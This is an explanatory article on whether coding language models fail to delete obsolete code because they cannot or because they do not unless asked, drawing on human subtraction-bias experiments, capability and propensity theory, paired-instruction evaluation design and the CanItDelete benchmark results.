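# Explicit deletion tasks versus unprompted deletion in language-model code edits

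## Why ask whether a model can delete code or merely does not

Large language models now write and repair a good deal of software. Repairs often involve removing code, such as a rule that no longer applies or a duplicate function. Researchers who compare the models' repairs with those of human programmers find that the models often leave such code in place. The models may be bad at removing code, or they may tend not to remove it unless asked.

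*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks based on real bug reports. A developer fixed one bug by removing an obsolete variable assignment. A model working from the same report kept the assignment but put it under an "else", so that it runs only when a new condition fails. Both versions pass the same tests, and the benchmark counts both as solved.

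In a similar made-up case, a shop no longer rounds its totals, but its program still rounds every total to a whole number. A customer complains about the price of cheese sold by weight.

```
# Before
total = price * quantity
total = round(total)

# The developer's fix
total = price * quantity

# The model's fix
if sold_by_weight:
    total = price * quantity
else:
    total = round(price * quantity)
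```

A test for half a kilo of cheese at 9 euros a kilo passes with either fix, since both give 4.50. The model's version still rounds the price of a 1.25 pen down to 1, and nobody will notice until somebody writes a test for pens. In other programs the leftover branch does no harm, but the next person to read the code still has to work that out.

One explanation for the model's fix is that it cannot delete code well. To remove obsolete code safely, a programmer has to find every piece of it, know where it ends, and make sure that nothing else relies on it. A model that loses track of any of this may do better to leave the code in place and work around it. The other explanation is that the model could easily have removed the line but did not when the request mentioned only a bug.

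A model that cannot delete code needs a different remedy from one that can but does not. If the model lacks the skill, an instruction to delete will produce botched deletions, and the model needs practice during training or tools that locate the code for it. If it has the skill, it might only need a sentence in the instructions, a test that fails while the old line remains, or training that rewards unprompted deletion.

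Ebrahimi and colleagues use the term "deletion avoidance" for the pattern they observe in patches, and make no claim about intent. They think models lack "control, not capability", and that coding models' training probably contains too little deletion. But their "control" includes stopping a deletion in the right place, which many programmers would count as part of being able to delete. Lack of control and lack of capability can also both be true, of different models or of different parts of one edit.

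Leaving unneeded code in place may affect whether maintainers accept a change, as well as how tidy the code is. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2026 review by the evaluation group METR, in which software maintainers looked at 296 machine-written changes that had already passed their tests. The maintainers accepted them at a rate 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and gave verbosity as one of their reasons for rejecting changes. It is unknown how much of that gap comes from code that should have been deleted.

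### Patches, tests and agents

A patch lists lines to remove from a program's files and lines to add to them. Programmers usually record an altered line as one removal plus one addition, so a patch can delete many lines without making the program smaller.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Most tests check only behaviour, so they catch a leftover line of code only if it changes a result they check.

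A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it search a project, open and edit files, and run tests over many steps. The program that supplies the tools and returns their output to the model is called the harness or scaffold. Harnesses differ in how they find code and apply edits, which can affect how much an agent deletes, so Ebrahimi and colleagues compared five models inside a single harness, OpenHands.

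Dead code is code that never runs. Obsolete code includes dead code and also code that still runs but gets in the way, like the shop's rounding rule. Duplication means that the same logic sits in two or more places, so a programmer who fixes one copy may miss the others. Refactoring means reorganising a program without changing what it does, for example by merging those copies into one. Refactoring is hard to score with ordinary tests because they passed before the edit and should pass after it, so an agent that does nothing passes too.

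### People overlook removal as well

Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and two colleagues at the University of Virginia published the standard human experiments in *Nature* in 2021. In one, they showed 197 passers-by on a university campus a Lego building whose flat roof rested on a single brick at one corner, above a figurine, and would collapse under a load. Each participant had to change the building so that it could hold a masonry brick over the figurine's head. They earned a dollar if they succeeded, minus ten cents for every piece they added. Adding supports works, but removing the corner brick lets the roof sit flat on the layer below, and the participant keeps the whole dollar.

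The experimenters told everyone that they could alter the building however they wanted, and also told about half of them that removing pieces was free. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, 40 of the 98 people without this reminder (41%) removed the brick, compared with 60 of the 99 who heard it (61%).

The reminder helps distinguish between two explanations for a low rate of removal. People may consider removing the brick and reject the idea, or they may never think of it. Someone who had already rejected removal would learn little from hearing that it was free, since the experimenters had only ever charged for adding bricks. If rejection were the whole explanation, the two groups should have behaved much alike. The 20-point difference suggests that a fair number of people would have removed the brick if they had thought of it.

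A reminder can also work as permission. A participant might think of removing the brick, suspect that this was cheating, and do it only after hearing that it was allowed. Another of the team's experiments suggests that this is not the full explanation. Participants had to make a grid of coloured squares symmetrical in as few clicks as possible, and clearing squares took fewer clicks than filling them. Some first practised on three similar grids, without feedback or any hint about removal. Of these, 63% cleared squares on the final grid, compared with 49% of those who had not practised. Practice gave them more chances to notice the option of clearing squares without telling them it was allowed.

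In a further experiment, people listed ideas for improving a miniature golf hole or for making it worse. Reminding them that they could add or subtract raised the share who listed at least one removal from 21% to 48% among those asked to improve the hole, and from 28% to 50% among those asked to make it worse. So a feeling that "improving" means adding cannot explain the whole effect.

All these puzzles were designed to favour removal, so their baseline removal rates are probably higher than they would be elsewhere. In a looser setting, Adams and colleagues examined replies to a new university president's request for suggested improvements. Of the 651 replies that proposed either adding or removing something, 70 proposed a removal.

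The finding has held up reasonably well. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Fillon and colleagues in 2022, and classes it as successful. Participants in that replication proposed 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. Unlike the Virginia team, Fillon and colleagues found fewer removals when the goal was to improve something.

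*People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) reports more mixed results from 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and 58 Swedish children. On neutral grids, the adults showed no preference for adding. On the Lego task, a preference for adding appeared only when the researchers grouped people who only added with those who both added and removed. Swedish adults removed more than American adults on some tasks, and nine- and ten-year-olds added more than adults on the grids.

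Juvrud and colleagues told every Lego participant that they could "add or take away" bricks (or the same in reverse order, which made no difference), and they demonstrated both moves on the grid. All of their participants therefore had roughly the reminder that Adams and colleagues gave to only half of theirs. The weak bias they found is about what the overlooking account predicts under those conditions, so it need not be a failed replication. The study does weaken the idea that the human preference for adding is equally strong everywhere.

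### The same puzzles for language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and that text is biased towards addition. *More is better* (Winter, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) found that English words related to adding have more positive connotations than words related to subtracting, and that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, shares this bias. The two studies below tested whether the bias carries over to how models solve problems. Neither involved code, and both used models from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind the systems in use in late 2026.

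Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, adapted the human puzzles into short written prompts and ran most of them hundreds of times per model. In one, the model had to turn the letters "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter, so "abba" and "bb" were both right. In another, it had to make two Lego towers, of five and four bricks, equal in height with the fewest pieces. In a third, it summarised an encyclopedia passage about the Roman Empire and then had to improve the summary, which the researchers presented either as the model's own work or as somebody else's. The table gives the share of usable answers that added a letter, a brick or words; a dash means the paper has no figure.

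| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palindrome from "abb" | 99.5% | 100% | 97.9% (405B version) | – |
| Two Lego towers | 76.4% | 100% | 1.9% (70B version) | – |
| Improve its own summary | 1.6% | 40.8% | – | 59.4% |
| Improve another's summary | 38.4% | 39.4% | – | 75.1% |

In the palindrome row, the models overwhelmingly added a letter, even though the prompt mentions removal, half the time as "remove or add". A mention of removal changed what many people did in the Lego experiment, so failure to think of removal is a poor explanation for the models' additions. But adding a letter is also a correct solution to this puzzle, and "abba" may be a more familiar string than "bb". When the starting string was "abab", the larger Llama model's share of additions dropped from about 98% to 67%.

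The brick-tower results are a reason to be wary of a general "addition bias". The smaller Llama model removed a brick in 98.1% of its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Running one prompt a thousand times measures a model's behavior on that prompt very precisely, but gives little evidence about its behavior on other prompts.

The summary task is closest to code editing because the model is given existing text and an open request to improve it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly shortened the summaries, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 98.4% of runs on its own. Only Mistral 7B mostly lengthened them. Word counts are a rough measure, since a revision can cut two sentences and add three, but the result conflicts with a bias toward adding that holds across tasks.

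The models also readily removed things that were obviously out of place. Santagata and De Nobili asked how they would change a ham and cheese sandwich that also contained banana. Claude 3.5 Sonnet only removed the banana in 99.9% of answers, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in all of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often removed it and added something new. Adams and colleagues had noticed a similar exception in people, who readily removed an absurd ingredient that the experimenters had planted. The soup recipes had no ingredient that was so obviously out of place. With five ingredients, all three models nearly always added more. Even with fifty, 37.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, 28.9% of Llama's and 10.7% of Claude's only removed ingredients. Obsolete code can stand out from the code around it as clearly as the banana did, or be as hard to pick out as one ingredient in a long soup recipe.

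Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, had people and models solve a symmetry puzzle on a four-by-four grid in writing and revise a news summary. People added in 57.0% of cases and GPT-4 in 70.7%. In a second study, new participants added in 54.2% of cases and the later model GPT-4o in 96.2%.

The researchers also varied how much work each route took. When removal became the easier way to make the grid symmetrical, the share of people who added fell from 65.7% to 29.2%, while GPT-4's share rose from 54.1% to 69.4%. It is hard to infer from this rise that GPT-4 failed to weigh effort when choosing between solutions, because nearly all of its grid answers were wrong. Only 1% to 4% were symmetrical, depending on the condition, compared with at least 80% of people's answers.

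The evidence from GPT-4o is firmer. Uhler and colleagues scored 61% to 73% of the grids it drew as correct, enough to analyse the correct answers separately. GPT-4o added squares in 95.2% of its correct answers, while people did so in 46.7% of theirs. Even when removing squares took fewer steps, GPT-4o added them in 94.8% of its correct answers. At least on this one kind of puzzle, a model that could solve the problem nearly always did so by adding.

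The verb in the instruction also affected length. GPT-4 lengthened 76.5% of the news summaries when told to "edit" them and 96.5% when told to "improve" them. People showed no reliable difference in that study, but they did in the next one, where the verb appeared more often. Studies of how coding models respond to open requests need to account for this effect, since "improve" is a natural word to use in such requests.

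Neither team tested a model on the same puzzle both with and without a mention of removal. The palindrome prompt always mentioned it, the tower prompt never did, and the grid instructions described both adding and removing to everyone. For code, the equivalent of the Lego reminder is to give a model the same program twice, once with an instruction to remove something and once with only a request to fix or improve it.

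## How the comparison separates capability from disposition

The model edits the same program under both instructions, and the explicit and open scores are the shares of obsolete code it removes in each case. Researchers treat the explicit score as a sign of capability, meaning what a model can do when it is clearly asked and tries. They treat the open score as a sign of disposition, meaning what the model tends to do when the request leaves the choice open. Both inferences need some care, because a model may fail at a task it is able to do or succeed by luck at one it isn't.

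### What it means to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow the old philosophical idea that people can do something if they would succeed on trying. In their version, a model has a capability if there is some set-up in which it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no position on whether models have intentions. A model counts as trying to delete obsolete code if that aim best explains its output.

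One proposed check of whether a model has a capability is to change the input. The output should change if the difference matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything will get 23 + 34 right, but it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

The same check works with the shop's rounding rule. If the shop still rounds cash payments, the program needs the line. A model that identifies obsolete code should then keep the line, while a model that deletes whatever the complaint seems to refer to will still remove it. Renaming the variable "total" should not change what either model does.

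Definitions of this kind face the well-known Lehrer–Chisholm objection. Kittle (2023) tries to explain its force in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders might well pick one up if she chose to, but the phobia stops her from ever choosing to, and it seems odd to conclude that she can. A model whose training had made it avoid deletion under every instruction would raise the same problem. Harding and Sharadin's test procedure discards outputs in which the model was not trying, and they warn that the evidence gets weaker as more outputs are discarded. An evaluator can at least report how often the model attempted a deletion when told to make one.

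Dispositions are defined similarly. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) quotes the philosopher David Lewis's 1997 definition, which says that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it would give that response on undergoing the stimulus. Glass is fragile because it would break if struck. On this definition, a model's disposition to delete code depends on the request. It has one disposition under "fix this bug" and perhaps another under "clean up this file". Swapping "edit" for "improve" changed how often GPT-4 lengthened a news summary, so any claim about disposition should include the exact wording of the request.

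### Measuring a tendency

Recent work on evaluation mostly calls dispositions "propensities". Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, use the word for what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The mathematics comes from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who start from a standard model of exam performance:

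```
P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),   where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that difficulty. The chance always increases with ability and is one half when ability equals difficulty.

More of a tendency does not always help. Somebody who takes no risks will do badly at investing, and so will somebody who takes every risk. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower limit and an upper limit, and multiply two curves together:

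```
P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − lower)) · σ(a(upper − θ))
```

Now θ is the strength of the tendency. The researchers steepen the curves when the limits are close together, and they choose A so that the chance of success peaks at 100% halfway between the limits. For a task with limits of −1 and 2 and a starting slope of 1, the chance is 100% at θ = 0.5, about 55% at either of the limits, and about 14% one unit outside them.

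A model with too weak a tendency to delete leaves the rounding rule in place, and one with too strong a tendency also removes code that the shop still needs. The battery from Romero and colleagues covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to hedonism, but none of them concerns code editing. So for now, anyone studying deletion has to use plain rates and count over-deletion separately.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also had to keep capability from affecting their measurements. A model may get a hard question about risk wrong because of its attitude to risk or because of its arithmetic. They therefore wrote questions easy enough that ability should hardly matter. Researchers cannot make real code that easy, but they can look separately at the code that a model has shown it can delete.

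They then steered twelve models with seven instructions, ranging from one extreme of a tendency to the other, and also ran each model without an instruction. For most combinations of model and trait, the measured tendency correlated with the instruction at 0.9 or more. The models' defaults varied much more. On the risk scale, where negative numbers mean seeking risk, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 by default and a small DeepSeek model scored 1.10, yet both followed instructions about risk with a correlation of 0.95. A model's default can therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves when instructed.

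It is less clear how much propensities add to predictions of success. On six benchmarks not designed around a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained one predictor on the capabilities each question requires and another on both capabilities and propensities. They scored the predictors by how often they ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Adding propensities raised that figure by 1.9 percentage points on benchmarks the predictor had not trained on, and by a negligible 0.15 points on those it had. Several of the benchmarks were exams, though, and answering an exam question involves less discretion than fixing a reported bug.

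### Observed workers and children with lists

In 1988, the work psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli drew the same distinction, calling what people can do "maximum performance" and what they will do "typical performance". They argued that an employer sees maximum performance only when people know someone is evaluating them, have accepted an instruction to do their best, and need to concentrate for just a short time.

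Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested the idea on 138 people who spent 90 minutes looking up prices in two online hardware catalogues. Participants worked alone, at computers that also had games. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in, watched for five minutes, and left. Participants found 0.65 correct prices per minute before the visit, 0.87 during it, and 0.70 afterwards.

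Effort explains much of the difference. People spent 82% of their time on the task while the experimenter watched, compared with 70% before and 59% afterwards. But effort alone did not explain performance in the last period, when search strategies also mattered. Similarly, a model that deletes more code when told to may also be working differently, for instance by searching the whole project for uses of a function before changing it.

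Developmental psychologists found a related pattern in how children memorise things. *Applying how adults rehearse to understand how rehearsal may develop* describes the classic method, from the 1960s. An experimenter pointed to a series of pictures, and 15 seconds later the child had to point to them in the same order. During the wait, the child wore a toy space helmet whose visor left the mouth uncovered, and an observer trained in lip-reading noted whether the child was repeating the names. Few five-year-olds repeated them, and most of the increase came between the ages of five and ten.

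Psychologists had two explanations for the younger children's results. The children may not have used the strategy, although it would have helped them (a "production deficiency"), or they may have used it without benefit (a "mediational deficiency"). Teaching the strategy is a way to find out which. *Teaching Awareness of Strategic Behavior in Combination with Strategy Training* (Kramer and Engle, 1981) studied 80 children with a mental age of about eight, half of them intellectually disabled. The experimenters taught some of them to repeat pictures aloud in groups of four. When later asked simply to remember as much as possible, the trained children recalled about 10 of 20 pictures and the others about 8.

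So the children could use the strategy, and it worked. But the training made no reliable difference to their scores on two other memory tasks, where nobody mentioned rehearsal.

*Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, conducted in 17 laboratories, largely confirmed the original pattern, but many of its five- and six-year-olds said the names aloud at least sometimes. *The development of memory maintenance strategies* (Miller, McCulloch and Jarrold, 2015) found that rehearsal training helped five- and six-year-olds about as much as eight- and nine-year-olds. If younger children recalled less only because they failed to rehearse unprompted, the training should have helped them more. The study was small, with eight children in each combination of age and training, but the same reasoning applies to code. An instruction may well increase a model's deletions, but people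 also remove more after a reminder, so the increase may not explain why the model deletes less than human developers do.

### One program, two instructions

An evaluator starts with a version of a program whose obsolete code is known, usually because a developer later removed it. Each piece of obsolete code is a target. In the shop's program, the target is the rounding line.

The evaluator then opens two fresh sessions with identical copies of the program. The model gets the complaint about the price of cheese in both, but in one session the prompt also tells it to delete the rounding rule. The model version, harness, tools, token limit and available tests stay the same. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists most of these among the elements that define an evaluation, along with the prompt template, the metric and the statistical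 analysis. If any of them changed between the two sessions, that change, rather than the instruction, could explain the result.

The same scoring rule applies to both patches. It might count a target as deleted if its lines are gone, the same logic has not reappeared elsewhere, and the program still passes its tests. If a person or another model judges the patches, the instruction that produced each one should be hidden.

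This design suits models better than people because the same model can be tested with and without an instruction to delete, in separate sessions, with nothing carried over between them. Adams and colleagues needed separate groups for their Lego experiment because people who had heard the reminder would still remember it in a second test. Klehe and Anderson's participants had already worked for 45 minutes when the observer arrived, so the earlier work could have affected their observed performance.

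Comparing a benchmark of deletion tasks with a separate benchmark of ordinary bug fixes would mix the effect of the instruction with differences between the tasks. Suppose a model deletes 80% of unused functions when told to, and 30% of obsolete branches while fixing bugs. Unused functions are easier to find and safer to delete than branches that still run. If the model would delete only 35% of those branches on request, the difference between the tasks accounts for 45 points of the 50-point gap. RepoClean, a benchmark for cleaning up code, tests the same repositories with two instructions, and CodeTaste compares specified refactorings with requests that only name an area to improve.

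With matched targets, E is the share the model deletes under the explicit instruction, and U is the share it deletes under the open one.

```
explicit–unprompted gap = E − U

ratio = U / E

conditional rate = targets deleted under both instructions
                   / targets deleted under the explicit one
```

The gap is the number of percentage points that the instruction adds. The ratio compares the two totals, regardless of which targets each contains. The conditional rate is the share of targets the model deleted when told to that it also deleted unprompted. This rate comes closest to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' use of easy questions because it excludes targets the model failed to delete when told to.

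When E is high and U is low, the model left code in place that it had deleted on request, so inability to make the edit is an unlikely explanation. If both are high, there is little to explain. If both are low, U is not evidence about disposition, because a model that botches deletions would score low even if it had a strong tendency to attempt them. A low E with a high U should be rare and most likely comes from a flaw in the experiment. For example, the explicit instruction may have led the model to delete so much that the tests failed.

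### An invented example

Suppose a model faces 100 targets. It deletes 80 when told to and 30 when not told to, and 28 of the targets are deleted in both cases. All figures in this example and its variations are invented.

| | Deleted unprompted | Kept unprompted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted when told to | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Kept when told to | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The gap between the explicit and unprompted deletion rates is 50 percentage points, and the ratio of unprompted to explicit deletions is 30/80, or 37.5%. Of the 80 targets the model deleted when told to, it also deleted 28 unprompted, a conditional rate of 35%. This is lower than the ratio because the other two unprompted deletions were of targets that the model kept when told to delete them. Perhaps it happened to rewrite a whole function in one session and not in the other.

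McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, checks whether chance could explain the gap. It excludes the 46 targets with the same outcome both times and uses only the other 54, the discordant pairs. If the instruction made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall on either side. They split 52 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance with a probability below two in ten trillion. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 39 to 61 points.

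The calculation assumes the targets are independent. If 40 of them sit in one repository where the model happened to do no cleanup, they behave more like one observation than 40. A careful analysis would resample whole repositories and report a wider interval.

### Does the model avoid deletion, or all extra work?

A model might keep obsolete code because it avoids deletion, or because it avoids doing anything nobody asked for. An additive control, a matched set of tasks where the right change is to add code, can help distinguish between these explanations. It is run under the same two kinds of instruction. For the shop, the missing code might be a check that rejects negative quantities. One session gets a bug report and a request for the check, and the other gets only the bug report.

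Suppose our model adds 85 of 100 such pieces when told to and 32 when not. The additive gap is 53 points, slightly larger than the 50 points for deletion, and the ratio of unprompted to prompted score is almost identical, at 37.6% for addition and 37.5% for deletion. The 50-point gap is then no evidence of a bias against deletion in particular, because the model seems to leave out most unrequested work of either kind. If the additive score had fallen only from 85 to 80, the deletion gap would have been 45 points larger than the additive gap, and a bias against deletion would be a much better explanation.

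The control does not rule out such a bias. The additive pairs may split about as unevenly as the deletion pairs, but the difference between the two gaps has a 95% interval of roughly −18 to +12 points. With this few targets, an extra loss of ten points for deletion would be easy to miss.

Gaps and ratios can also lead to opposite conclusions. If deletion falls from 40 to 20 and addition falls from 80 to 50, addition loses more points, but deletion loses a larger share of its starting score. A safer comparison matches the two sets so that their explicit scores are close, and reports both measures.

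Matching changes by difficulty is not enough, because the bug report may imply some changes more strongly than others. If a missing check causes the bug, any competent fix will add the check, but an obsolete branch may be only loosely related to the report. A fair control pairs changes that are about equally optional. Somebody has to judge how optional each change is, preferably before seeing any results.

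### Noticing, choosing and carrying out

To delete obsolete code unprompted, a model normally has to notice that the code is obsolete, choose to remove it as part of the current job, and carry out the deletion without breaking anything. As a rough calculation:

```
U = P(notice) × P(choose, having noticed) × P(carry out, having chosen)
```

If the explicit instruction names the exact target, the model has little left to notice or choose, so E mainly measures how well it carries out the deletion. Provided that the model carries out deletions equally well in both sessions, U divided by E is the share of obsolete code it notices multiplied by the share of noticed code it chooses to remove. In the invented example, that product is 37.5%. A model would get this result if it noticed half of the obsolete code and chose to remove three quarters of that, or if it noticed three quarters and chose to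 remove half of that.

The two-instruction comparison cannot distinguish these cases because the explicit instruction changes several things at once. It identifies what is obsolete and where it is, permits the model to remove it, and makes removal part of the goal, so a patch that leaves it in place is incomplete. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses "assistance" for any change to the input that lets an unchanged system do a task better or with less work, and naming the target clearly counts.

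Intermediate instructions can separate some of these ingredients. Each of the following would go with the same program and the same bug report.

| Instruction | What it adds to the bug report | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "You may remove code that is no longer needed." | Permission, and a reminder that removal is an option | Whether the model was waiting to be allowed |
| "List any code that could be removed. Do not edit anything." | A reason to look | Whether the model can spot the targets |
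| "Also remove any code that this fix makes unnecessary." | Permission and a goal, but no location | Whether the model can find and delete the targets once deletion is part of the job |
| "Delete lines 40 to 52, which are obsolete." | Location, permission and goal | Whether the model can carry out the edit |

Suppose the invented model lists 75 of the 100 targets when asked for a list. If it also noticed those 75 while fixing the bug, it chose to remove about half of them. But asking for a list prompts the model to search for targets, and it may not search at all when asked only to fix a bug. The list shows what the model can notice, so 75% is probably too high an estimate of what it notices unprompted. In that case, half is too low an estimate of how often it chooses to remove the targets it notices.

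The permission-only condition also brings deletion to mind, as the Lego reminder does. An evaluator could add a condition that gives information but no permission, such as the sentence "lines 40 to 52 affect this bug". If that sentence increases the deletion rate as much as the permission does, lack of permission was probably not the main obstacle.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, offers a more formal version of this approach. It breaks a task into steps and measures success on each step under three conditions. "Natural capability" is success with no help, "intrinsic capability" is success when the model is given correct results for the earlier steps, and "resilience capability" is success when it is given wrong ones. An instruction that names the exact lines to delete resembles the condition with correct results. To test the condition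 with wrong results, an evaluator could tell the model that lines the program still needs are obsolete. A model that deletes those lines too can follow an instruction to delete, but it has not shown that it can tell which code is safe to remove.

### Why the explicit score is a lower bound

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed in *some* set-up, and no evaluator can try every set-up. A clearer instruction, a better search tool or a larger token budget might turn a failed deletion into a successful one. The invented model's explicit score of 80 out of 100 is therefore a minimum estimate of its capability, and the gap between what it can delete and what it does delete may be more than 50 points. This matters most when both scores are low, because a low explicit score may be due to a poor prompt rather than a lack of capability.

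Some failures may not be attempts. Suppose that in 8 of the model's 20 failures, it left the target alone and commented that other programs might depend on it. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the evaluator would exclude those 8 and score the model at 80 out of 92, or 87%. That figure would overstate the ability of a model that declines the hard cases, so evaluators should report it alongside the plain score.

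The lower bound also depends on the successes being real. A model that deletes half the program will incidentally remove most of the targets, and a model trained on a public repository's history may reproduce the developer's patch from memory. Scoring therefore has to penalise over-deletion, and repositories created after the model's training cutoff are safer to use than older ones.

Repeated runs can distinguish tasks a model cannot do from tasks it does inconsistently. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) runs each model three times per task, treating the share of tasks solved at least once as the ceiling of its capability and the share solved all three times as the floor of its reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model that at first solves nine of ten tasks on every attempt. The model has lost capability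 if it later solves only six, still on every attempt. If it can still solve all nine, but none of them on all four attempts, it has lost reliability, and its floor falls to zero while its ceiling stays at 90%.

A study of deletion could use the ceiling to estimate what a model can do, but it should not subtract the average open score from that ceiling. A model that deletes each target on half of its runs, whether or not it is told to, averages 50% in both conditions. Its ceiling, the chance of deleting a given target at least once in three runs, is 87.5%. Subtracting the open average from the ceiling would give a gap of 37.5 points, even though the instruction has no effect.

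## Building and scoring tasks that ask for deletion

An evaluator scoring a model on explicit deletion needs requests to remove code and a reliable record of which lines should be removed. Ebrahimi and colleagues collected 200 such cases in CanItDelete, a benchmark they described in July 2026. Each case comes from a real commit (a recorded change to a project) in which a developer deleted lines from a file and added none. The model therefore has no new code to write, and any code it adds suggests an error.

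### From 79,074 edits to 200 tasks

The researchers searched the histories of the 100 most-starred active GitHub projects in each of Python and JavaScript. They found 79,074 edits that only deleted lines from a file, or 74,485 after removing duplicates. To find hard cases, they ranked these edits by the length of the file, the number of lines deleted, and the number of separate places where the developer deleted lines. They converted each measure to a percentile, the share of candidates with the same value or a lower one, and averaged the three.

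```
difficulty = (p_length + p_deleted + p_places) / 3
```

An edit at the 90th percentile for file length, the 80th for lines deleted and the 70th for number of places to edit scores 0.80. Using percentiles avoids having to decide how many extra lines of file are as hard as one extra place to edit. The formula ranks edits by size and spread, and Ebrahimi and colleagues do not offer it as a prediction of how often models will fail.

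They kept the highest-scoring file from each commit and then the top 200 of those files, without looking at how any model performed. In the median task, the file has 1,551 lines, and the developer deleted 34 of them in four places. Every task has deletions in at least three places.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the requests. It received the old file, the developer's patch, the file's path and the commit message, and had to describe the whole deletion briefly without mentioning a patch. A language model then checked each request twice. In one check it had only the request and the old file, to see whether a reader could find every place to edit. In the other it also had the developer's patch, to see whether the request matched it. Finally, one of the researchers confirmed that the request covered every substantive deletion and asked for nothing more.

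The median request is eight words long. It names what to delete, but the model still has to find each piece of code in a long file and work out where that piece ends.

### What counts as a deletion

An ordinary program scores the results, without a language model judge or a test suite. In a simplified, invented task, a shop gives customers a loyalty point for every transaction, and the request is "Remove loyalty points from refunds and exchanges."

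```
def sell(customer, item):
    charge(customer, item.price)
    customer.points += 1

def refund(customer, item):
    charge(customer, -item.price)
    customer.points += 1

def exchange(customer, old, new):
    charge(customer, new.price - old.price)
    customer.points += 1
```

The developer deleted the points line from "refund" and "exchange" and left it in "sell".

| The model's edit | Result |
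|---|---|
| Deletes the line from "refund" and "exchange" | Passes |
| Does the same and adds a comment explaining why | Passes |
| Deletes the line from "refund" only | Fails: incomplete deletion |
| Deletes the line from "sell" and "refund" | Fails: incomplete deletion, and it also removes a line that should stay |
| Turns the lines in "refund" and "exchange" into comments | Fails: incomplete deletion |
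| Puts those two lines under "if False", so that they never run | Fails: incomplete deletion |
| Puts those two lines under a new setting, "if points_on_returns" | Fails: incomplete deletion, with code added |
| Deletes all three copies | Fails: over-deletion |
| Deletes the right two and renames "charge" to "bill" | Fails: unrelated change |

A scorer that only counted deleted lines would accept the edit that cut the line from "sell" and "refund", because it removed two copies. The CanItDelete evaluator uses the surrounding code to tell identical lines apart, so deleting one copy earns no credit for another. A test checking that refunds and exchanges earn no points would accept the commented-out and disabled versions, because the program behaves correctly with either.

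This strictness may penalize good edits. Suppose the developer removed a feature but forgot an import that only that feature used. A model that also deletes the import has arguably done the better job, but the evaluator would probably count it as over-deletion because the developer's version still has the import.

### Results for twelve models

The table shows each model's success rate on the plain requests and the share of its failures that fell into each of three categories. The remaining failures include misplaced cuts, broken syntax and edits that deleted both too little and too much.

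| Model | Success | Kept target, added code | Removed part of target | Over-deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 12% | 40% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 21% | 6% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67% | 24% | 11% | 39% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67% | 15% | 21% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66% | 18% | 13% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65% | 16% | 41% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 35% | 23% | 32% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 48% | 19% | 31% | 33% |
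| MiniMax-M2.1 | 46% | 28% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B | 18% | 32% | 26% | 9% |

All twelve models solved 9 of the tasks, and no model solved 19 others. Incomplete deletion, where some of the target remains, makes up 69.8% of all failures. It accounts for most failures in every model except GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, which more often removed the whole target but also changed something else.

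Keeping the target and adding code accounts for about a quarter of all failures in Ebrahimi and colleagues' breakdown, about the same share as partial removal and slightly less than over-deletion, although they describe it as the dominant failure. They see it as the same behaviour as Guard-and-Go, their name for a patch that keeps the code a developer removed and adds a condition or bypass around it. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, kept the target and added code in about 5 of its 42 failures, and only partially removed the target in about 17. A model that has deleted part of the target is more likely to have overlooked the rest than to be avoiding deletion, so the best model's failures seem to come mostly from a lack of skill.

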